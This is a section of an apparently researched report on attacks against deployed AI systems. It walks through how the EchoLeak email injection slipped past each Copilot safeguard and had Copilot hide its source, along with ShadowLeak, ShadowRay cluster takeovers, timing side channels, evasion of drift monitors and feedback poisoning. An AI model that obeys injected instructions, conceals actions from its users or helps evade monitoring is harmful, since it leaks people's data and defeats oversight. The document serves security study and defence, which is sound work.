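In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending one email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards.

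The attacker needed no access to Copilot, and the victim only had to use it normally. The email stayed in the victim's mailbox until they asked Copilot a question about internal work. Copilot then retrieved the email together with confidential documents. Following instructions in the email, it put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. The victim's software automatically requested that address when it displayed the answer, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

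Microsoft had several safeguards that should have stopped this. The first was a classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed the email, which was worded as a request to its human reader. Nothing then separated the outsider's text from the company's documents, so both ended up in the same input.

The next safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. Such a link would have exposed data only if the victim clicked it, so the attack used an image, which software usually loads as soon as it displays a page.

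A final safeguard allowed images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The victim's software contacted this service, which passed the request on to the attacker. In the email, the attacker had also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the answer gave the victim no clue where the instructions came from.

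Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

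Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind is true only in a limited sense. The exploit worked on a real product, but in a controlled demonstration with no known victims, and it had a close predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a malicious email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, which the user had to click for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had a version of the attack that needed no click.

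Other companies' products had similar problems. A flaw called ShadowLeak let hidden text in an email direct ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find private data in a user's Gmail account and send it to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

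### Limiting the damage

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats EchoLeak as a combination of an outsider's email, access to private content, a model that followed the email's instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak. The model's tendency to follow such instructions is the hardest to remove, so operators have good reason to focus on the other three.

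Each option makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text away from internal documents, and Microsoft reportedly gave customers a way to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. An employee who asks what a supplier wrote last week would then get a poor answer. An assistant limited to fewer files can answer fewer questions. Blocking outside links and images is probably the least limiting option for an assistant that only summarises documents, but it doesn't suit one whose job is to search the web.

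Published success rates for prompt injection are easy to misread because an attacker can try many times. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a defence, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one works. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance could be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the same defence stops every version.

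Many tests also use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can change the wording until the attack works. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tries to be more realistic by varying its attacks on agents connected to online business software. But a test of the model alone can still miss what mattered most in EchoLeak, the link filter and list of approved domains that determined whether any data left the company.

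### Private records and expensive requests

Membership inference needs little more than a normal account. If the fraud detector's API returns probabilities, an attacker can compute the loss for any payment whose correct label they know. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, though the researchers had supplied the training data themselves. Encrypting the training data doesn't prevent leaks from the trained model (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024, *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*). The main defence is differential privacy, which adds noise that usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Academics study membership inference heavily, but they often test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which can make the attacks look more useful than they are. If an attack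 identifies 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, 90% of the people it flags in a balanced test are members. But if only 10 people in 1,000 are members, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 99, so only about 8% of those it flags are members.

An attacker can also send requests that take an unusual amount of computation to answer. A language model produces one token at a time, so a question that leads to 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many steps as one that leads to 200. The operator of a free chatbot pays for all of them. Conventional translation models have a similar weakness. In 2020, a team led by Ilia Shumailov found inputs that made Microsoft's Azure translation service respond thousands of times more slowly. Operators can limit the length of answers, the time per request and the spending per user, but these limits also cut off honest customers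 with long documents. If the operator limits spending for the whole service, an attacker can use up the budget and shut everyone else out. Academics have studied these attacks much less than the others. Laboratory tests can measure the extra computation for a single request, but they usually leave out how a busy service shares its machines among thousands of users, which determines whether other users notice the attack.

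## How are the servers and software that run models attacked?

The attacks in the previous section used a model's normal inputs and outputs. An attacker can also break into the servers and software that run the model. They can then take the model file instead of copying the model query by query. Academics have studied these break-ins much less, as the count from Chen and Babar's tables showed.

### The layers under a model

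Suppose the bank runs its analysts' assistant on its own servers. An analyst's question first reaches a gateway, which checks who is asking and forwards the question to the right model. Serving software runs the model and returns the answer. A large model may need several machines, so a cluster scheduler decides which program runs on which machine. Each program usually runs in a container, which separates it from other programs on the same machine. The model's calculations run on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Model files, documents and logs are kept in storage.

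| Layer | What an attacker can gain there |
|---|---|
| Request gateway | Keys to the models behind it; users' questions and answers; control of outputs |
| Serving software | The weights; users' data in memory; control of outputs |
| Cluster scheduler | Computing power on every machine; the passwords and keys of the programs it runs |
| Container | One program's files and passwords, or the whole machine if the attacker gets out of the container |
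| Accelerator | Computing power; weights and users' data in its memory |
| Storage | The weights, documents and logs; control of later outputs by replacing a model file |

Someone who controls the scheduler can start a program on any machine, so they can often reach the other layers too. The best-documented attacks on AI servers began with the scheduler.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train and serve models. Users can submit any command as a job, and Ray runs it. For years Ray didn't check who the user was, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run commands on the cluster.

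This is safe if only the company's engineers can reach the dashboard. But according to Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks, Ray's deployment guide and many ready-made templates set the dashboard to accept connections from any network. A machine with a public address could then be open to the whole internet. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't known the dashboard accepted jobs.

Oligo announced its findings on 26 March 2024, according to R Street's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers. The oldest remote-control session it saw dated from 5 September 2023, before the weakness was public.

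The attackers mostly wanted computing power. They installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and one attacker reached 148th place among 3,216 miners in a shared pool. They also copied files of scrambled passwords. Oligo found much more they could have taken, including database passwords, private login keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. One compromised machine was answering live queries. Oligo says an attacker could have changed the answers but does not report seeing this happen.

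Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It noted that renting one GPU machine from Amazon could cost $858,480 a year. At that price, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost a billion dollars. *Towards Secure MLOps* misreports the estimate as the theft of more than $1 billion worth of data, but Oligo did not estimate the data's value.

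### A flaw or a design choice?

Anyscale already knew that Ray lacked authentication, because researchers had reported this and four other vulnerabilities in late 2023. The company fixed the other four, but argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the lack of authentication was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

Anyscale reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone with access to the dashboard is supposed to be able to run code, so the protection has to come from the network outside the cluster. Ray's documentation included a warning about this. Anyscale also feared that a built-in password check would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

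Critics thought Ray's default settings should have been safer. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of Orca Security suggested that Ray could at least block connections from outside the local network unless the user chose otherwise.

Because of this argument, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities marked the flaw "disputed", a label that doesn't indicate who is right. Many scanners skip disputed entries, and Google's vulnerability database didn't list this one at the time. Users also had no corrected version to install. A company could run the newest Ray, get a clean result from its scanner and still be open to attack by anyone.

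Anyscale's position makes sense for an operator who has read the documentation and controls the network. It is a weaker defence of how the company distributed Ray, because a warning in the documentation does little good when the setup examples contradict it.

### The second campaign

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) that new attackers had been exploiting the same weakness, possibly since September 2024. The attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processing power and disguised their programs as system services. They also hid their GPU use, so Ray's dashboard showed 0% while a mining program was running. They shut down rival miners and used captured clusters to find new victims. Comments in their code suggest that a language model wrote some of it.

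One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also stole database passwords and used some machines to flood websites with traffic. Another server exposed 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

Taking down the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. They distributed their software through GitLab, a code-hosting service, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours.

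Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The count covers exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and includes some decoys.

Three days after the report, Anyscale announced authentication for Ray. Version 2.52.0 shipped with it off by default, although *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) had described it as an "opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on unless the user turns it off. GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) lists the off-by-default setting as a vulnerability in its own right. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default from version 2.59 for single-machine clusters and from version 2.61 for all clusters.

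The new protection is a token that every machine and user of a cluster shares. The token doesn't expire, and an eavesdropper on the network can read it unless it is encrypted separately, so Ray's developers still tell users to isolate their clusters. Anyscale has in effect adopted the fix its critics wanted without accepting their description of the problem. Google's database now includes the weakness, but the entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), was still marked as disputed in October 2026.

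### Bugs in serving software

Other recent vulnerabilities are plain programming errors. One of the most serious of 2026 was in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that a malicious video link could make vLLM reveal the address of some of its data in memory. Operating systems choose these addresses at random so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is where. A second bug let the attacker write past the end of a block of memory. By combining the two bugs, someone without an account could run their own code on the server.

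GitLab's vulnerability database lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 and later, before 0.14.1, which fixed the problem. Only servers running a model for video were at risk. Orca Security dates the disclosure to 2 February 2026 and knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote.

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the video flaw but had another. Some downloaded models come with their own code, and vLLM has a setting that stops it from running that code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that vLLM ignored the setting for two families of models, so a malicious model repository could take over the server. Developers had already fixed the same problem twice in other parts of the program but missed the two files for these models.

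A third case is a bug in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on anything from a laptop to a server. The bug is in an optional component that spreads the work over several machines. Before copying data, the component checked that the destination was large enough, unless the destination was an empty array. In that case, the data overwrote other memory. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that without logging in, attackers could use this to crash an exposed server or run code on it. The bug affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers fixed it in build b12658, released on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck published the details.

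Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects for building and running language models. Two researchers labelled them by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

| Type of software | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and user interfaces | 21 | 210 | 10 |
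| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Model serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |

(The table leaves out the smaller categories.)

The surprisingly low figure for serving software partly reflects where people searched. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws, and its users may have preferred easier targets. The later problems in vLLM and llama.cpp also suggest that the low figure is weak evidence of safety.

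### How many servers are exposed?

To exploit most of these flaws, an attacker must be able to reach the server. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs for running or building language-model services. They identified each program by signs such as its page title and usual port number. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, nearly half of which ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. The researchers sent requests to samples of each type of service and found that many let anyone use sensitive functions without logging in.

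The total includes 24,531 notebook servers and more than 118,000 user interfaces, some of which were presumably meant for public use, so it isn't a count of vulnerable model servers. The count also depends heavily on the search method. Hou and colleagues found only 365 Ray services because they searched for one component, Ray Serve. Seven months later, Lumelsky and Elbaz used a different search engine to count Ray dashboards and found over 200,000.

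*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a newer, smaller count by researchers at the company Mysterium VPN. They found 36,769 exposed AI services, of which only 2% required a login at the web-server level, though some of the others may have had their own login pages. Mysterium VPN sells privacy software, so it benefits from alarming figures.

Wang and colleagues checked 63,243 public services for known flaws and found that 45.6% had at least one that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than 90% of these vulnerable services ran just three programs: Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify. This is mildly encouraging, because safer default settings and automatic updates in those three projects could protect most of the vulnerable services. But the counts don't distinguish a student's hobby server from a hospital's assistant, so they are a poor measure of how much harm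 attackers could do.

### What timing and packet sizes reveal

Some leaks need no bug. They arise because many customers share the same hardware.

Before a language model answers, it must process the whole prompt and compute a set of numbers for each token. Many prompts start with the same long instructions, so serving software stores these numbers in the KV cache. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens, the software reuses the numbers and the answer starts sooner.

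A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. On hardware that performs 300 trillion operations a second, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes

(2 × 70 billion × 1,000) / 300 trillion ≈ 0.47 seconds.

If the numbers are already in the cache, the hardware only has to load them. At 0.3 megabytes per token and 2 terabytes a second, this takes about 0.00015 seconds. Anyone who measures the delay before the first word can therefore tell whether someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

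*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how to recover another user's prompt this way. The attacker sends a guess at the first token and measures the delay. If the answer comes faster than usual, the guess was right, and the attacker adds a guess at the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens, but guessing one token at a time takes at most a million attempts, and far fewer if the attacker tries likely words first.

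The attack is harder across the internet. In the example above, one extra token saves less than half a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can vary by more than that. The paper's estimate of the time difference assumes a stable network. The attacker also can't repeat a guess and average the results, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and every later one looks like a match.

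Checking for a long text that the attacker already has, such as a leaked contract, is much easier because reusing it saves much more time. *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit in which outsiders could tell from the timing when commercial services reused stored prompts. The signal therefore exists outside the laboratory, but detecting reuse falls far short of reading a stranger's message.

A provider can stop the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat the processing of common instructions for every customer, which the cache was meant to avoid. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise where customers share only part of the cache. This protects people only if the software can tell which text is private. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account at the model provider, a cache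 that separates accounts won't separate those customers. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits how well gateways keep prompts apart.

Encrypted traffic can also leak information, because encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. Chatbots usually send an answer token by token as the model generates it, so an eavesdropper on the network may learn the length of each token in order. These lengths can be enough to guess the subject of a conversation and sometimes the wording. The provider can add random padding, which uses more bandwidth, or send several tokens at once, which makes the text appear in bursts.

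*Mirage* also mentions speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives faster, which gives an eavesdropper another clue.

### Running models on someone else's account

Someone who steals an API key can use a commercial model, or sell access to it, without breaking into a GPU server. The key's owner gets the bill. If the model costs $15 per million tokens and the thief generates 20 million tokens an hour, the owner loses $7,200 a day.

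Gateways are attractive targets because one gateway may hold keys for several model providers. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* summarises Microsoft research which found that attackers had exploited two flaws in LiteLLM gateways to install cryptocurrency-mining software and steal API keys. Palmer (2026) reported two more LiteLLM flaws in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* on 15 October 2026, six days before the malicious release described earlier. The attacker behind that release was also looking for access to models.

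The OpenAI tokens that Oligo found on compromised Ray clusters carried the same risk. Oligo reported them to OpenAI but didn't say that anyone had used them.

A provider can't easily spot the theft, because the thief's requests carry a valid key. The bank can limit the damage by giving each application its own key with a spending limit and, where the provider allows it, restricting each key to the bank's own network addresses. These are standard precautions for any cloud password, but a thief can run up a large bill more quickly with a key for an expensive model.

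### Are these just ordinary software flaws?

The evidence mostly supports the view that missing logins, memory errors and stolen keys are old problems with known solutions. Wang and colleagues classed 81.5% of the vulnerabilities they studied as traditional types, such as faulty access control. There is less support for the view that machine-learning researchers have nothing to add.

Many of the other 18.5%, which they call specific to language models, are also familiar. Over half of these 98 flaws involve careless handling of things like model files and prompt templates, and the most common kind is unsafe model loading, which predates chatbots. Another 24 arise when software uses a model's output without enough checks, for example by running it as a database command, which programmers have known for decades not to do with text from outsiders.

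Ordinary security practice would therefore prevent many of these attacks. Firewalls and authentication would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns. Software updates would fix the known flaws in many of the public services that Wang and colleagues checked, without new research on attacks. Established testing methods also work on serving software. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, which automatically sends a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that break it.

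But security teams may have to adapt their methods. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Ray, which version 2.52.0 fixes. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that companies may struggle to find their copies of Ray, because engineers often install it as a Python package, which may not appear in the usual software inventories. Misuse is also harder to spot on a cluster that normally runs unfamiliar code on busy GPUs, because cryptocurrency mining can look much like training.

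Timing leaks are a clearer exception. A patch can't simply remove them, because they come from a cache that is working as intended. Someone has to measure how much an attacker can learn and how much speed a provider would lose by keeping customers' cached data separate, which requires knowledge of how language models process text.

Ordinary security practice also does little to detect an intruder's subtle changes to a model's behaviour. A hash check can reveal that someone replaced the fraud detector's file, but not that they altered the copy in the server's memory or the scores after they left the model. The bank might notice only that the detector was approving slightly more payments than last month, which could equally be due to a change in customers' habits.

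## How can monitoring and retraining be attacked, and how well are deployed systems watched?

An attacker who changes a deployed system gradually may never set off an alarm, because staff expect some drift. The bank has to distinguish attacks from harmless drift when it monitors the system, and retrain it on data from honest customers without including the attacker's.

### What a monitor compares

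A monitor collects numbers about a running system, compares them with a reference and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. For a bank's fraud detector, the numbers can describe inputs (the average payment), outputs (the share of payments blocked) or performance (the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent). Performance matters most, but the bank may not know which payments were fraudulent until customers dispute them weeks later. In the meantime, it has to rely on inputs and outputs.

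Suppose the bank tracks the average payment at each shop, and an alarm fires when a shop's weekly average moves more than £100 from the reference. A gang runs a shop where the average payment is £200, and it wants to charge stolen cards about £800 each without standing out, so it raises the average by £50 a week.

| Week | Average | Difference from last week | Difference from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
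| 0 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 (alarm) |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the bank compares each week's data with the previous week's, the alarm never fires, even though the average has moved by 0.60 after 12 weeks. If it always compares with week 0 instead, the alarm fires in week 3.

But a fixed reference also flags harmless drift. An honest shop that starts selling more expensive goods will set off the alarm every week until someone checks the shop and resets its reference. If a busy analyst also resets the reference for the gang's shop, the gang gets another two weeks before the next alarm. The bank could use both kinds of reference, one to catch sudden jumps and one to catch slow changes, but its staff would have more alarms to investigate.

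### Drift that a detector misses

The gang stays hidden because the threshold allows small changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some changes escape even a detector with unlimited data and no tolerance for differences.

Most drift detectors compare the overall mix of data in two windows, such as the last seven days and the seven days before, and ignore the order within each window. If a pattern repeats with the same length as the window, every window contains the same mix. For example, once a gang has settled into using stolen cards only on Saturday nights, any seven-day window includes one night of this fraud, so comparing two windows shows no change.

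The changes that escape depend on the reference window.

| Reference window | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Sliding (the period just before the current one) | A pattern that repeats with the length of the window |
| Fixed (the first data collected) | A pattern that repeats with the length of the current window and has the same average as the reference |
| Growing (all data so far) | Changes during the initial reference period, if the data then stay at that period's average |

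The fixed reference that caught the gang's price rises therefore has a blind spot of its own.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, with 500 runs for each setup. One repeating pattern escaped both a sliding window and a fixed reference of 100 points, but a fixed reference of 150 points exposed it clearly. So an attacker would need to know or guess the window lengths, and a bank of several detectors is vulnerable only to changes that escape all of them. The results matched the theory with one exception, but the researchers didn't attack a monitor in real use, and they warn that such patterns may be numerically unstable.

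Engineers can also use a blind spot deliberately. When the same researchers looked for a leak in a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak.

Detectors that check one feature at a time also miss changes in how features relate to each other. A gang could, for example, keep its payment amounts and hours within their usual ranges but make all its large payments at three in the morning.

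### Fooling the model and the monitor together

An attacker may have to evade both the model and its monitor. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The detector ranks new files by how unusual they are, and in most of the experiments a human analyst inspects the top 500. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector does not rank it in the top 500.

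The attacker in this study knows a tenth of the training data and practises on imitation models. They can add material to a malicious file but can't remove any, because removing material could break the file. In one of the two datasets, they can safely change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

Yang and colleagues found cases where an attack fooled the classifier but not the drift detector. The two tools measure different things, and a file can fall on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary without resembling an ordinary harmless file. Defenders therefore have good reason to use both, but an attacker can plan for both. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) describes an attack that alters malware while trying to keep measures of drift low.

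Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning. To keep its classifier up to date, their imagined security company retrains it on the files that its drift detector rates as most unusual. The attacker adds a backdoor trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a public platform where the company collects samples. An analyst who checks these programs will correctly label them harmless. The drift detector then selects the most unusual ones for retraining, which helps to poison the classifier. The experiment assumes that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which isolates the effect of poisoning but makes the attack easier than in practice.

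### Fake drift and ordinary false alarms

An attacker may also want to set off the drift alarm, because some systems respond to drift by replacing the model automatically. At a first warning, these systems start saving recent data and training a new model on it, and if the drift continues, they switch to the new model. Someone who fakes drift can therefore get a good model replaced by one trained partly on false data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) had already pointed out that most detectors treat drift as unrelated to the model in use, although attackers adapt their behaviour to that model.

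Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, injected false data into 12 data streams, half of them artificial. In one experiment they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. With five standard drift detectors, the classifier still performed acceptably when up to 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the detectors could no longer choose the right moment to update the classifier, and in many cases its accuracy approached random guessing. With the researchers' own detector, designed to filter out suspicious data, accuracy did not fall sharply even at 25%.

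The false labels were random, so an attacker who chose them carefully might do more damage with fewer. However, few attackers could corrupt a quarter of a bank's labels.

Detectors also raise false alarms when nobody is attacking. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested them on 30 simulated days of census data with no drift. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, sorts data into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. In a batch of 50 records, each bin holds only about five, so the shares vary widely by chance.

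| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm (of 30) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

(The figures are averages over five runs.)

Other detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but one of them, with its default settings, almost never detected the real drift that Singh later added. Singh also writes that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same number with or without them.

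A bank that applies PSI to each small shop could get an alarm from nearly every shop every day. Staff would soon ignore the alarms or switch them off, and the gang in the first example could then act faster.

### Poisoning a model after launch

Retraining gives outsiders a way to change the model. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from conversations. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoning because, in some of its worst posts, it was repeating users' words at their request, which requires no learning.

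*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) includes a simple case that shows how small errors build up. Suppose the fraud detector includes an estimate of the normal payment at a shop. At each update, it keeps a share *c* of the old estimate and takes the rest from new data:

new estimate = *c* × old estimate + (1 − *c*) × new data

If the estimate is right at the start and an attacker shifts every batch of new data by the same amount Δ, the expected error after *t* updates is Δ(1 − *c*<sup>*t*</sup>). With *c* = 0.8 and a shift of £50, the error is £10 after one update, £18 after two and about £47 after twelve. It keeps rising towards £50 as long as the new data is shifted.

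Changing *c* doesn't solve the problem, because a larger *c* slows the correction of accidental errors as well as the attack. If the old estimate never loses its influence, its original errors will keep affecting later estimates.

This is a worst case, because the attacker shifts all the new data. If the gang controls 1% of the payments in each batch, it can move the average by only 1% of the shift. But an attacker can also react to what the model learns. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) distinguishes static poisoning, where the attacker corrupts part of the data at the start, from dynamic poisoning, where the attacker watches each update and adjusts. A gang that increases its shift after every update isn't limited to £50.

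*The Like Trap* (2026) applies gradual poisoning to a recommendation system that shows users posts similar to the ones they have liked. The users were language models, and the attacker's posts came in five stages. Users liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that, so a test of 50 rounds would have missed most of the attack. Human users might not move through the stages as readily.

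### Poisoning through upvotes

Companies that run chatbots often train new versions on users' ratings of answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that users can attack this training even though they can't write the model's answers and each person's votes are a tiny part of the total.

In one attack, a user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when it is false. Later training on this feedback makes the false answer more likely, even when a different user asks an ordinary question. The researchers tried to teach a model that a made-up animal called a wag exists, that false financial news was true, and that it should write code that skips a security check on web connections. The main tests used 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them malicious.

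| What the attacker promoted | Choice of the false or insecure answer in two-option questions | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 5% before, 51–65% after | None in the main tests |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | None in the main tests |
| Insecure code | 53% after | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. When the researchers mixed 100 malicious ratings with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, so a popular service may not be much safer than a small one. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such a test would not have detected the attack.

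The open-ended results are more relevant to a real chatbot, since people rarely give it two answers to choose from, but they are much weaker except for insecure code. In a preliminary test, false statements appeared in 16% of open-ended answers, but this required 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings to be malicious. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a new fact. A second training method produced far lower figures, 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended ones, although they describe the results as comparable.

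The experiment used small open models with about 7 billion parameters and simulated feedback. A commercial provider might filter out a hundred similar prompts from one account, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work on a major chatbot.

A company can limit how much one account's feedback counts, though an attacker can open more accounts. It can also test each new version of the model on a fixed set of trusted cases and return to the previous version if the results get worse. The bank could use payments that investigators have checked by hand, but such a set becomes outdated as fraud changes.

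### Logs as a target

To investigate an alarm, staff need records of what people sent to the system and what it returned, and those records can be as sensitive as any other data the company holds.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz checked the public systems of the Chinese developer DeepSeek for weaknesses. Within minutes it found a log database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly blocked public access. Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported the exposure that week.

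Wiz also found that anyone could run commands on the database and fully control its operations. An intruder might therefore have been able to delete or rewrite entries as well as read them. Wiz didn't test this, because it limited itself to listing what was there.

In the second campaign against Ray clusters, described in the previous section, attackers hid their mining programs' GPU use, so the dashboard showed 0% utilization. This was an attack on monitoring, although published counts would probably list it as theft of computing power.

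*METANOIA* (2025), a paper on software that detects intrusions from records of what programs do, reports mixed evidence on whether attackers can fool such software. Earlier research found that standard attacks failed, partly because an attacker has to respect the records' structure and order in time. A more recent study evaded existing detectors by modifying system logs automatically. If an attacker's activity gets into the records a detector learns from, the detector may then treat later attacks as normal. METANOIA replays old data to avoid forgetting it, which makes it more sensitive to this kind of poisoning.

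Attackers can also target automated tools that read logs, because logs contain text that outsiders wrote. Suppose the bank's chatbot copies each customer's message into a log with one event per line. If the software doesn't remove line breaks, a customer can write a message whose second line looks like a separate event, such as an administrator approving a change. If a language model reads the log and decides what to show the analysts, the message could also include instructions to ignore the account, an attack called prompt injection. There is little public evidence that attackers have misled AI tools this way, so for now the concern is based mostly on how the tools work.

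The bank can store outsiders' text separately from the system's own records and copy all logs to a machine where the chatbot's server can add entries but not change them. It can also compare its logs with a record an intruder can't easily edit, such as the cloud provider's bill. To limit the damage from a leak, it can delete keys and personal details before storing anything, but investigators may need them.

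### Why rare attacks are hard to find

Even with untampered logs and a good detector, rare attacks are hard to find among ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
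| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, checking them all takes about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 11,000.

A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and staff review only requests that both flag, they will see 81 real attacks and about 100 false alarms, but miss nine more attacks than with one detector. In practice, the second detector will often repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if engineers trained both on similar data.

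Grouping requests by account can help more. An honest customer who sends 100 requests causes one false alarm on average, whereas an attacker who sends 100 malicious requests from one account causes about 90. The attacker can respond by using many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported.

### What practitioners do

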